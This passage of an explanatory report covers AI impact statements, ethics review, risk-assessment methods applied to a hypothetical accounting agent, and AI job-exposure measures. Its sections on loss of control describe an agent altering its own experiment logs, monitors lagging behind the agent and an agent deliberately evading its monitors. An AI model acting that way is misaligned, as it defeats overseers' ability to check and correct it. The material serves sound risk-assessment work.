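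One of their scenarios connects job displacement to extinction. Companies run entirely by AI outcompete those run by people, first perhaps in finance and manufacturing and later in mining and forestry. Once these companies can supply one another, they no longer need human workers or customers, and people lose the bargaining power that comes from having something to trade. The machine economy's resource use or waste could then make the Earth uninhabitable without anyone planning it. Critch and Krueger offer this scenario as a possibility, not a forecast, and each step needs its own evidence. Given this scenario, the agent's maker could also ask whether client firms will still have people who can run them, a question missing from the X-Risk Sheet.

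### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, good and bad. The statement did not count towards the page limit. The conference gave authors little official guidance, as Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) note in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*.

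Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. About 10 per cent of papers in effect opted out, for instance by declaring the question "not applicable", which the rules allowed. The rate was 25 per cent for theoretical papers and 2 per cent for applied ones. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, and some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on such questions.

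The statements leaned towards good news. On average, each contained synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, though word counts are a crude measure. Ashurst and colleagues also cite Nanayakkara's team, which read 300 statements more closely and found bias as a theme in 24 per cent and labour in only 6 per cent, which suggests that few researchers thought of job loss without a prompt.

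In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, just under half of authors had spent less than an hour on their impact statements. This is unsurprising, because the conference set no quality standard for them. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that asked whether authors had discussed potential negative impacts. Any discussion now counted towards the page limit. Authors got one extra page for this and other new requirements, but they could use it for other material. A one-year trial with so little guidance does not show that impact statements cannot work.

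### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Researchers have usually finished the work by the time they write a paper, so Stanford University tried asking these questions earlier, while researchers were still seeking funding. American universities already have ethics boards, but these protect the people who take part in a study. Under federal rules, the boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the study's results.

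Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year of the Ethics and Society Review, which they set up with a Stanford institute that funds AI research. The process had four steps:

1. Applicants described their project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and explained how their design would reduce them.
2. The institute chose the proposals it wanted to fund on merit.
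3. At least two academics from different fields read each of these proposals and commented on its risks.
4. The panel either cleared the project or asked for changes and further discussion, and the institute held back the money until the review was complete.

The requirement to explain the design was added because applicants in early versions tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

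The panel reviewed 41 proposals in that year, 6 large and 35 small. It sent back all 6 large ones and 10 of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. On 26 of the 35 small projects, panellists raised a risk the applicants had not mentioned.

One large project planned AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools might use the research to justify replacing teachers. The applicants had written that their tools would multiply what teachers could do, and the panel wanted to know what in the design would make this true. The applicants cited research that ranked teaching among the jobs AI was least likely to displace, and they promised to design the system assuming a teacher is in the room. The promise is much more useful than the ranking because someone can check the design. But it binds only the applicants, so a company that later copies the tutor could adapt it for use without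 a teacher.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58 per cent of them said the review had influenced their design. But in interviews, only 4 of 16 researchers could name a concrete change, such as rethinking the project's main question to put privacy first. Six others could not yet name one because their projects were at too early a stage, but they thought the review had influenced their work and would continue to. Another had already collected the data the panel criticised, so even a review before funding can come too late.

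The review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by November 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024). Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for projects of up to $75,000, still requires a one-page risk statement and lists the panel's recommendation among the selection criteria.

### What conferences and funders require now

The three main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, now use some mixture of impact or ethics statements, checklists and ethics flags, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers flag papers that seem to need ethical scrutiny, for example over their data or potential for misuse. Flagged submissions to ICLR rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

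Nishi and colleagues studied whether flags change research by comparing flagged ICLR submissions that were rejected or withdrawn with the versions that later reappeared in public. Across 446 papers, authors changed nothing related to the concern in 217, mainly changed the wording in 153, and changed their methods or procedures in only 76 (17 per cent), for instance by removing information that identified people. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

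The study could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, so it may understate the effect. But some of the 76 may have changed for unrelated reasons. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper, and that conferences review ethics before the experiments are done.

Funders assess a project's ethics and effects on society in different ways. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, found that the US National Science Foundation judged proposals partly on their broader impacts, but that funders' wording generally stressed benefits and gave applicants little reason to mention harms. According to UIDP, a network of universities and companies, the European Research Council asks applicants to assess the ethics of their own proposals and then has experts examine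 them. UIDP adds that UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, may reject a proposal if it disagrees with the project's approach to ethics. These checks can cover consent and data protection as well as effects on society, so a project can pass them without anyone having considered unemployment or extinction.

### Objections

All these tools rely on researchers to judge their own work, even though a publication or a grant is at stake. Hendrycks and Mazeika try to counter this with question 10, which requires researchers to argue against themselves, but the answer in their own sample sheet, for a paper on why AI systems might seek power, is "N/A". Stanford's panel showed that outsiders are better at finding risks, but they cannot always get researchers to act. A quarter of the researchers interviewed at Stanford could name a concrete change, and 17 per cent of the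 ICLR papers were changed. The two figures measure different things, but neither is evidence that outside review often redirects a project.

Another objection is that the effects of research are too remote to predict. Critch and Krueger largely accept this, but argue that researchers can steer their work even if they can't forecast its results. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that early choices are hard to undo, citing an estimate from aircraft and other engineering that about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. This is a good reply for a team building a product. For example, the team building the accounting agent would decide early whether it can edit its own logs, and that choice would be hard to reverse once clients depend on the system. The reply is weaker for someone proving a theorem, who may have nothing useful to write.

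Disasters in complex systems often have many contributing causes, such as tight deadlines, weak safety teams and operators who have learned to ignore alarms. Counting only direct causes would miss most of these. Hendrycks and Mazeika think that demanding a direct causal link between a piece of research and a catastrophe, or between a safety paper and a catastrophe prevented, rests on an outdated view of accidents.

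They are right about accidents, but indirect benefits are easy to claim. Four of their five sample sheets credit the paper with improving "safety culture", and none gives a way to check this. A researcher who claims an indirect effect should at least say who would act differently and what evidence would show it. The engineer with the log monitor could predict that two other companies will adopt it within a year, then check whether they did. Longer chains of cause and effect require team methods such as bow tie analysis, which maps the causes and consequences of a single event. Indirect harms should be treated the same way as indirect benefits. If the company takes credit for the monitor's influence on its rivals, it must also count the pressure its agent puts on them to release their own agents.

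## Methods for finding unintended consequences

A questionnaire can only find harms that its questions bring to mind. Industries with a long record of risk assessment also use more open-ended methods, in which several people search for harms together and usually draw a diagram of what they find. Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten techniques from these industries and considered how AI companies could use them. Six of the ten find harms or map how they come about. (The others include the Delphi technique, for pooling expert forecasts, and risk matrices, for ranking risks.)

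| Method | What the team puts in | What it gets out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk taxonomy | Risks already on record and a scheme for sorting them | An ordered list whose gaps suggest new risks | Looks more complete than it is |
| Scenario analysis | A few forces that will shape the future | Several possible futures and the risks in each | Depends on who picks the forces |
| Fishbone method | One harm and some categories of cause | Causes, and the causes behind them | Misses causes that act on each other |
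| Bow tie analysis | One event, its causes and its consequences | A diagram of the controls, including missing ones | Has room only for straight chains |
| Causal mapping | Events that a group thinks matter | A map of influences, including loops | Gives no likelihoods |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Unacceptable losses and a model of who controls what | Ways that control could fail, and new safety requirements | Slow to learn and apply |

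### Lists of known risks

A team builds a risk taxonomy by collecting known risks, sorting them into categories and looking for gaps. Koessler and Schuett try this with a classification that sorts global catastrophes by the system that breaks down, how the damage spreads and why people fail to prevent it. The classification includes AI only as a weapon. They combine its food supply category with people's tendency to trust machines too much and arrive at a different danger, in which the food supply comes to depend entirely on AI and then collapses.

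Building a taxonomy takes a lot of work (Google DeepMind's taxonomy of risks from language models has 23 authors), so most teams will borrow one. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a free public database, combines many of them. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted 87 per cent of them into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as fraud, overreliance on AI and environmental harm. Most of the rest were too vague to sort or were not really risks. A second scheme sorts the risks by whether a person or an AI system causes them, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the harm arises before or after deployment. Only 13 per cent of the risks arise before deployment and 62 per cent arise after it, so the repository is less helpful for finding dangers that arise during development.

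Slattery and colleagues suggest that companies use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when they review a design. This would help the maker of the accounting agent. One subdomain covers job automation, which the X-Risk Sheet leaves out, and another covers races between developers. A third covers dangerous capabilities, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* lists skill at developing AI among them.

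A checklist of this kind would still miss a good deal, because the repository does not record how likely or severe a risk is, or how one risk affects another. Suppose accounting firms stop hiring trainees, and ten years later they have too few experienced accountants to notice the agent's mistakes. The checklist has a box for lost jobs and another for overreliance on AI, but a team could tick both without seeing that the lost jobs lead to the overreliance.

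The repository also leaves out taxonomies written for a single industry, so risks peculiar to accounting may be absent. It can only contain risks that somebody has already written down, and the average framework covers just 8 of the 24 subdomains. Only 7 per cent of frameworks mention risks from several AI agents interacting. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) shows that the list grew from about 770 categories of risk in August 2024 to over 1,700 in December 2025. Much of that growth comes from adding frameworks and doesn't mean that the dangers doubled, but a company that had copied the first version would have missed many categories added later.

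The number of entries for a risk reflects how often people who write taxonomies list it, not how much harm it could do. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the repository with 1,612 risks. Inequality and worse employment account for 3 per cent of those entries, competition between developers for 1 per cent, and exposure to toxic content for 8 per cent.

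### Working forwards and backwards

In scenario analysis, the team starts from the technology and reasons forwards. It picks a few driving forces, meaning events or trends that will shape the future, and combines them into several stories. It then discusses what could go wrong in each.

For the accounting agent, one force might be how fast such agents improve, and another might be whether the law requires a qualified person to sign a company's accounts. Two possibilities for each give four futures. If agents improve fast and the law requires a signature, firms might keep a few senior accountants to sign accounts that nobody at the firm can check any more. The rule would then make people appear to be in charge when they were not. Someone working from a list of AI risks would be unlikely to think of this harm, because it comes from the agent and the rule together.

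The stories also provide warning signs. If the time accountants spend on each set of accounts before signing fell from a day to ten minutes, the company would have reason to think this future was arriving. But Koessler and Schuett found little evidence that scenarios developed this way come true, and the method gives no guidance on which forces to choose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes another difficulty. Developers often assess a model early in its life, but many harms emerge only once other companies have built it into their products.

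The fishbone method starts from a harm and works backwards to its causes. The team writes the harm at the head of a fish-shaped diagram and draws a bone for each category of cause, such as equipment, people, methods and management. It then keeps asking "why?" along each bone until the answers stop being useful. In one example, the harm is a failed aircraft tyre. One cause under equipment is mismatched tyres, which happened because a mechanic replaced an old tyre with a newer type.

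Suppose the harm at the head of the fishbone diagram is "the agent alters its own experiment logs". Under "equipment", the agent could do this because it had permission to write to the log folder. An engineer granted that permission while fixing a fault, and the agent kept it because nobody has the job of reviewing old permissions. This last answer is the most useful because it applies to every permission in the company. Koessler and Schuett also suggest looking for moments when nobody is watching the model, such as when researchers change shifts.

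The fishbone method takes little time or money, but a team that leaves out a category will miss every cause in it. For example, a company that uses only technical categories will not discover that its sales staff promised a client bookkeeping with no human supervision.

### A bow tie for trainee posts

Bow tie analysis puts one unwanted event in the middle of a diagram. Causes go on the left, with the controls that might stop each one from causing the event. Consequences go on the right, with the controls that might limit the damage. More careful versions also record what could make each control fail.

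The table is an illustrative bow tie for the accounting agent. The central event is that a firm buys the agent and stops hiring trainees.

| | Cause or consequence | Control | How the control could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | The agent takes over the routine work from which trainees learn | A training mode in which the trainee does the work first and the agent checks it | Managers turn it off to save time |
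| **Left** | The maker advertises the agent as a replacement for junior staff | A sales policy that promises better accounts, not fewer people | Sales staff find that savings sell better |
| **Left** | Rival firms cut their staff and then their fees | None within the maker's power | |
| **Right** | Graduates cannot find a first job | Paid placements, partly funded by the maker | Funding stops in the first bad year |
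| **Right** | Too few people become experienced accountants | The profession tracks new entrants and acts on a fall | The figures arrive after years of lost training |
| **Right** | Errors and fraud go unnoticed | Independent audits by people | The auditors rely on the same agent |

The entry with no control is probably the most useful. Even a conscientious maker cannot stop firms from competing on price, so any control on that competition has to come from governments or the accounting profession. The last column shows that several controls depend on people giving up money or time.

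The diagram also oversimplifies, because a bow tie can't show a consequence on the right feeding back into a cause on the left. For example, if too few people become experienced accountants, firms will find it harder to train beginners and will rely on the agent even more. Koessler and Schuett warn that both bow ties and fishbones ignore such interactions, and that a bow tie often sets out what people already know without producing anything new.

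### A causal map of the agent's experiments

Causal mapping handles loops better. A group lists events relevant to the problem, clusters related ones, and draws an arrow wherever one event makes another more or less likely. The group then looks for loops and for events where many arrows meet. In a map for a project to connect renewable energy to a local electricity grid, missed deadlines, higher energy prices and tenants who declined to sign up all led to higher costs.

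On a map for the accounting agent's other skill, machine-learning experiments, the main loop might run like this:

1. The agent runs experiments that show its maker how to build a better agent.
2. The maker builds it.
3. The new agent runs more experiments, and better ones, so the next version arrives sooner.

Competition creates a second feedback loop, because each company's faster release pressures its rivals to spend less time on testing. Safeguards need people at every stage to read the experiments, adjust the monitoring software to each new version and decide what the agent may do.

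The safeguards could fall behind without anyone making a mistake or breaking a rule, and without any single moment at which control is lost. Suppose that the first agent runs 20 experiments a week and the safety team can review 25. Each new version doubles the number of experiments, while the team's capacity grows by 10 per cent. After three new versions, the agent runs 160 experiments a week and the team can review about 33, or roughly a fifth of them.

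The map should also include the arrows that slow the loop down. For example, experiments need expensive chips, good ideas may become harder to find, and the agent could help review its own successors' work, though that creates another loop to examine. Causal mapping can show the team what to measure, such as the share of experiments that a person has read, but not which arrows are strongest.

### Who can stop the agent, and how fast

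STPA, which engineers developed for complex systems that include software, treats safety as a problem of control. It starts from the assumption that harm can come from the way parts interact, even when no part fails. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies this to AI, noting that an AI system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. The method has four steps:

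1. Define the losses to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back.
3. For each instruction, find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe instruction.

An instruction, such as one to pause the agent's experiments, can be unsafe in four ways. The safety team might never give it. They might give it at a harmful moment, such as halfway through installing a new safeguard. They might give it too late, or end the pause before anyone has found the problem.

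In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) tried STPA on an AI coding agent working in an imaginary AI company, whose safeguards they reconstructed from public documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and others. They rejected bow tie analysis, partly because it needs a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. One of the eight hazards they identified is that safeguards no longer match what the model can do. The accounting agent's experiments were leading towards this hazard.

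Under this hazard, Carlucci and colleagues examined the unsafe instruction of a shutdown order that comes after the agent has already done damage. The safety team might know that it should act but have to wait for approval, or the warning might sit in a queue. They cite a March 2026 report in which OpenAI gives a delay of about 30 minutes for reviewing its internal coding agents. An agent that started an experiment every two minutes would start 15 in that time, so a monitor that worked perfectly could still be too slow.

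They also used a related method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which considers how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a hazard. It suggested several ways for good safeguards to decay:

- Exceptions to the rules accumulate, and staff remove alarms that have never caught anything.
- The company installs a more capable model overnight, while its monitors are still tuned to the old one.
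- The agent's code gradually fills the company's software, including the tests that are supposed to catch the agent's mistakes.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation of its code along with the code, and then tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code for themselves.

A third method is to search published safety policies for gaps. The search found an official with the power to widen a model's use inside the company before a full audit, but no one with a matching power to narrow it. A company may have such a person without saying so, but outsiders cannot check.

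This trial shows that the methods can identify specific and plausible dangers from public information alone, but not that any of them has occurred. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank the dangers because they had no data on how often each might happen. They also used language models to suggest many of the candidates, and another team might have drawn a different control structure. FRAM assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it is poorly suited to analyzing an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

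STPA's inventors say it finds more causes of accidents than other methods do. Koessler and Schuett report that this is disputed and that STPA may just find different causes. They suggest starting with a bow tie and saving STPA for complicated problems, which makes sense for the trainee posts. For the experiments, where the danger comes from delays and loops, the company would do better to start with a causal map and STPA.

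### Dark speculation

People tend to judge future risks only by what has already happened, which Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues call the Lucretius problem in *Dark Speculation* (2025). Databases of past AI incidents don't solve it. Ziosi and colleagues note that many of these databases rely on voluntary reports, which may favour the incidents that attracted the most attention over the most likely or most severe ones.

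Carpenter and colleagues borrow a method from terrorism insurance. In 2024, a US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the time of day, the amounts of explosive and radioactive caesium, and the wind speed and direction. No such attack had ever happened, but this detail let the insurers work out which of their customers' buildings and workers it would affect.

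The proposal for AI divides the work between three groups:

1. Writers produce detailed stories of catastrophes, including what causes each one and what might limit it.
2. Underwriters, the people at insurance companies who price risks, estimate how likely each story is and how much damage it would do.
3. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process starts again.

The mathematics comes from insurance. In its simplest form, the total loss over a period *t* is the sum of the losses from each event:

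X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here *N(t)* is the number of events in that period and each *Z* is the damage from one event. If events of a given kind happen at an average rate of *r* a year and cause an average loss of *m* each, the expected loss is *r* × *m* a year.

For example, the writers might describe a faulty update that makes accounting agents at thousands of firms falsify their books in the same way, so that banks stop trusting company accounts and stop lending. If the underwriters estimate that this would happen once in 200 years, with an average loss of $20 billion (both figures are illustrative), the expected loss is $100 million a year. An estimate based only on past events would be zero, because nothing like this has happened.

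Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. Writing stories moves events from the third group into the second. Underwriters can then quantify those events, but the total still omits catastrophes that nobody has imagined.

Carpenter and colleagues conclude from their model that the writers and underwriters should be independent of each other. There are also practical reasons for this. Writers would be tempted to drop their strangest ideas, which the process needs most, if they had to defend a probability. Underwriters judging their own stories would be tempted to believe them. Vivid detail makes a story more convincing, although each added detail makes that exact story less likely. Carpenter and colleagues expect their process to correct excessive pessimism as well as complacency,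 but it can correct pessimism only if the underwriters are free to say that a frightening story is very improbable.

This independence may be hard to maintain. Each group learns from the other as the process repeats, so the writers will soon find out which stories the underwriters take seriously and may start writing more of those. Regularly replacing some of the writers would help. A deeper problem is that underwriters normally rely on records of past claims, and none exist for AI catastrophes. Without those records they have to guess, and separating the groups can only reduce the bias in their guesses.

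### How these methods go wrong

The most common failure is to list only familiar risks. Ziosi and colleagues find that many leading AI companies' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do, such as help with weapons or AI research, and pay less attention to how people will use it and what it will have access to. If the accounting agent's list of risks would fit a medical chatbot equally well, the team has probably copied it.

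*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) also criticises assessments that cover only commonly cited hazards. It proposes that assessors start with the features of the particular system: its capabilities, its knowledge and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do). They then trace paths from these features to possible harms, and from harms back to features. The accounting agent, for example, can make payments, knows tax law and has access to many clients' books at once. Given these facts, assessors might ask whether the agent could use what it learns from one client's books to help that client's competitor, a risk that no general list is likely to include.

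If a diagram shows exactly one cause for each harm, the team probably stopped at the first plausible answer. "Firms hire fewer trainees because the agent is cheaper" is true, but it leaves out fee competition, sales promises and the cost of teaching beginners. A company that accepts this explanation may change its prices and expect the problem to go away.

If every arrow in the diagram runs from left to right, the team has left out feedback. This omission is most dangerous for the agent's experiments, because without the feedback loop the agent appears to speed up research by a fixed amount, and a fixed number of reviewers seems sufficient. The team may not notice the mistake until several versions of the agent later, when the reviewers are far behind.

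An assessor can learn as much from the list of people who attended a workshop as from the diagram they produced. Koessler and Schuett recommend workshops that bring together different parts of a company and, for new and highly uncertain problems, a variety of stakeholders. If only engineers and managers attend, their diagram may show "time saved" as the only effect on bookkeepers. Outsiders might have objected, as the panellists in Stanford's Ethics and Society Review often did.

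Wisakanto and colleagues use the term "unknown knowns" for risks that stay hidden because of blind spots in the assessment method. Assessments that leave out the affected workers can easily miss risks in this way. For example, a bookkeeper could explain that matching invoices by hand is dull but is also how beginners learn what a false invoice looks like. The engineers who automated the task may have thought it was the safest one to hand over.

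## Measuring which jobs AI could do

To estimate the accounting agent's effect on jobs, its maker first needs to know how much of the work AI could do. Economists usually split an occupation into tasks, score each task and add up the scores to get the occupation's exposure. The result depends heavily on who scores the tasks and what they count.

### From tasks to a score

Most exposure scores start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks people do in about 1,000 occupations. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) used it in *GPTs are GPTs* to produce the scores that most later researchers build on or dispute. The title means that GPTs, the models behind ChatGPT, may also be general-purpose technologies, like printing or the steam engine.

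Under their rule, a task is exposed if access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs for it, at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. Each task gets one of three labels:

- **E0:** AI would not halve the time, or would make the result worse.
- **E1:** a language model alone would halve the time.
- **E2:** a language model alone would not, but software built on top of one could.

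An E1 task scores 1, an E2 task 0.5 and an E0 task 0. The half score reflects the extra investment the software would need. Eloundou and colleagues admit that the 50 per cent threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but chose it because raters could easily interpret it.

The table applies the rule to a short list of accounting tasks. The tasks, labels and time shares are all illustrative.

| Task | Type | Label | Score | Share of working time |
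|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match payments to invoices in the client's system | Core | E2 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Check the ledger for unusual entries | Core | E2 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Draft the notes to the year-end accounts | Core | E1 | 1 | 10% |
| Question managers about missing records | Core | E0 | 0 | 15% |
| Write spreadsheet formulas | Supplemental | E1 | 1 | 5% |
| Count stock in a warehouse | Supplemental | E0 | 0 | 10% |

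O\*NET marks tasks as core or supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks twice the weight. The weights here add up to 10, so the occupation's exposure is:

(2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 10 = 0.5

They also report a lower bound, which counts only E1 tasks, and an upper bound, which counts E2 tasks in full. For this list, the bounds are 0.3 and 0.7. Some later studies weight tasks by the time they take, which gives this list a middle score of 0.45.

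None of these figures is the share of work that would disappear. The E1 tasks take up 15 per cent of the accountant's time, so doing them in half the time saves 7.5 per cent. The E1 and E2 tasks together take up 75 per cent, so the saving would be at least 37.5 per cent if someone also built the software for the E2 tasks. A firm could use that saving to employ fewer accountants or to take on more clients. The score does not distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one.

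In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80 per cent of US workers were in occupations with at least 10 per cent of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent in occupations with at least half exposed. Higher-paid jobs tended to be more exposed, unlike in some earlier studies of machine learning. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) averages Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores by occupational group and gets 0.069 for construction and extraction and 0.741 for computing and mathematics.

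### How much credit to give unbuilt software

The half score for E2 tasks largely determines how many workers count as exposed. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, tested this with the 2023 ratings and with new ones. For the new ratings, they gave seven AI models news and research passages about current AI and had them rate nearly 19,000 tasks. Each model had to split a task into parts and label it based on the part that takes the most time. They also made a version that weights the seven models to fit records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for.

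The table shows how many million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Credit for tasks that need extra software or image analysis | 2023 ratings | New ratings | New ratings, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The same 2023 task ratings therefore give anywhere from 5.5 million to 74.1 million highly exposed workers, depending on how much credit is given to tasks that still need software to be built. Mouchel and colleagues conclude that the right amount of credit is a value judgement that no data can settle. That seems right for a national statistic. The accounting agent's maker has an easier choice because it is building the missing software itself, so it should give full credit to every task its agent will cover.

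The new ratings also substantially changed the scores of individual occupations. In the version fitted to Claude use, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. However, the fitting procedure favours whichever model gives the lowest scores, because about 92 per cent of the tasks used for the fit had no recorded Claude use. As a result, one low-scoring model received half the total weight.

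### What people use AI for

In March 2026 Anthropic published observed exposure, a measure by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory that counts only tasks for which people already use Claude at work. It works as follows:

1. The task must have a 2023 score of at least 0.5.
2. It must appear at least 100 times in the sample of Claude's work-related traffic, or about 0.0025 per cent of the total. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the sample came from August and November 2025.
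3. The task counts in full if Claude does it automatically, and half if Claude only assists a person.
4. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by working time.

Suppose accountants often use Claude to help draft notes, have it write spreadsheet formulas automatically, and use it for nothing else on the illustrative list. Their observed exposure is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.1, compared with a time-weighted score of 0.45 under the 2023 rule.

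Claude covered 33 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematics, far below Anthropic's theoretical figure of 94 per cent. The theoretical figure is well above the 0.741 average for the same group, although both come from the 2023 ratings. Anthropic weights tasks by time and occupations by employment, which may explain some of the difference. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75 per cent. About 30 per cent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had none.

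Records of use are better evidence than a rater's opinion, but these records come from only one company. If every accounting firm bought an agent built on another company's model, accountants' observed exposure to Claude could stay near zero while AI took over their work. The first step also excludes any task that raters wrongly dismissed in 2023, however often people now use Claude for it.

Massenkoff and McCrory then tested whether exposed workers were losing their jobs. They used a US household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30 per cent with no exposure. If AI were putting people out of work, the gap between the two groups should have widened after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The change in the gap was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

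They estimate that the test could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so a smaller effect could escape notice. If unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3 to 6 per cent, they would expect to see it. Overall US unemployment also doubled in the 2007–2009 recession, from a higher base. Before ChatGPT's release, the exposed workers earned 47 per cent more on average than the other group and were much more likely to have a graduate degree. A change in interest rates or office hiring could therefore affect the two groups differently, which could hide an effect of AI or be mistaken for one.

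The rate at which workers aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations fell by 14 per cent compared with 2022, a result that was only just statistically significant. There was no such fall among older workers. Some of these young people may have stayed in their old jobs, found different work or gone back to studying. But an assessor would also expect this pattern if firms stopped hiring trainees before dismissing anyone. It might easily not show up in the unemployment rate, because people looking for a first job often have no previous occupation on record.

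### Simulated work and real projects

In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) have a language model show how it reaches its estimate instead of giving only a single score. The model plays a worker who has a chatbot. It splits a task into steps, estimates how long each one takes and then works out how much time the chatbot would save. Wan and colleagues run this three times and take the middle result. The method is part of EconEvals, a set of tests developed mainly at Stanford University.

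AI could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks in 46.6 per cent of US occupations, according to a step-by-step method of estimating time saved. A conventional rubric, in which tasks are rated against a list of what AI can supposedly do, gave 68.7 per cent. Taking restaurant reservations shows why the figures differ. The rubric put the time saved at 80 to 100 per cent, but the step-by-step method put it at 0 to 25 per cent, partly because a chatbot without access to the restaurant's systems can't update the waiting list or message the guests.

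The 46.6 per cent cannot be compared with the 19 per cent from 2023, which counted workers instead of occupations and required a saving of half the time. It also comes from a simulation in which no worker did the tasks. The advantage of the method is that a bookkeeper could read the steps and point out what the model had missed, which is impossible with only a score.

Among tasks on which AI could save at least a quarter of the time, 79 per cent had little or no recorded Claude use. One example is calculating an online shop's revenue and expenses, where a chatbot could help check bank statements against payment records. Physical work was the most common obstacle to saving time, followed by obstacles such as live interaction, privacy rules and companies' private software. Private software matters less for the accounting agent, because Wan and colleagues assessed only chatbots, and the agent's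 maker intends to connect it to its clients' systems.

Two other tests have AI produce finished work. GDPval, from OpenAI, has 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, mostly office work. Workers supplied the tasks, which ask for products such as a legal brief. Wan and colleagues think these tasks are better than their own, but estimate that producing them cost more than $500,000 and note that GDPval covers less than 5 per cent of US occupations.

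*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects, most of them collected from people who work through Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the necessary files and the work that a professional delivered. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average and include game development, architecture and data analysis. An AI agent gets the same brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the professional.

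In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which introduces the top-scoring model. Three other models in the same comparison scored between 17.9 and 21.3 per cent. A company's job assessment based on the 2025 result would have been badly wrong within 13 months.

The index measures something much closer to replacement than the 2023 scores do, but a rate of 41.3 per cent does not mean that AI can take 41.3 per cent of freelancers' income. The median project cost $200 and the mean was $633, so a few expensive projects account for much of the money. If nine projects cost $200 each and one costs $8,200, an agent that completes four of the cheap ones has an automation rate of 40 per cent but replaces only 8 per cent of the spending. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also report the dollar value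 of the projects an agent completes.

The index excludes work that needs physical labour or contact with other people, such as an accountant ringing a client about a missing receipt. It also excludes some work that evaluators could not easily judge. On the other hand, the automation rate does not capture cases where a freelancer uses AI to do twice as much work, which could leave other freelancers with less to do.

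### How far the scores agree

AI models now do much of the rating in this field, but their ratings differ. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the 2023 rubric to three newer models and found a 3.6-fold spread in mean exposure, with agreement as low as 57 per cent. The choice of model also changed the estimated economic effect of exposure at county level, which was negative and significant with one model's scores but positive and not significant with another's.

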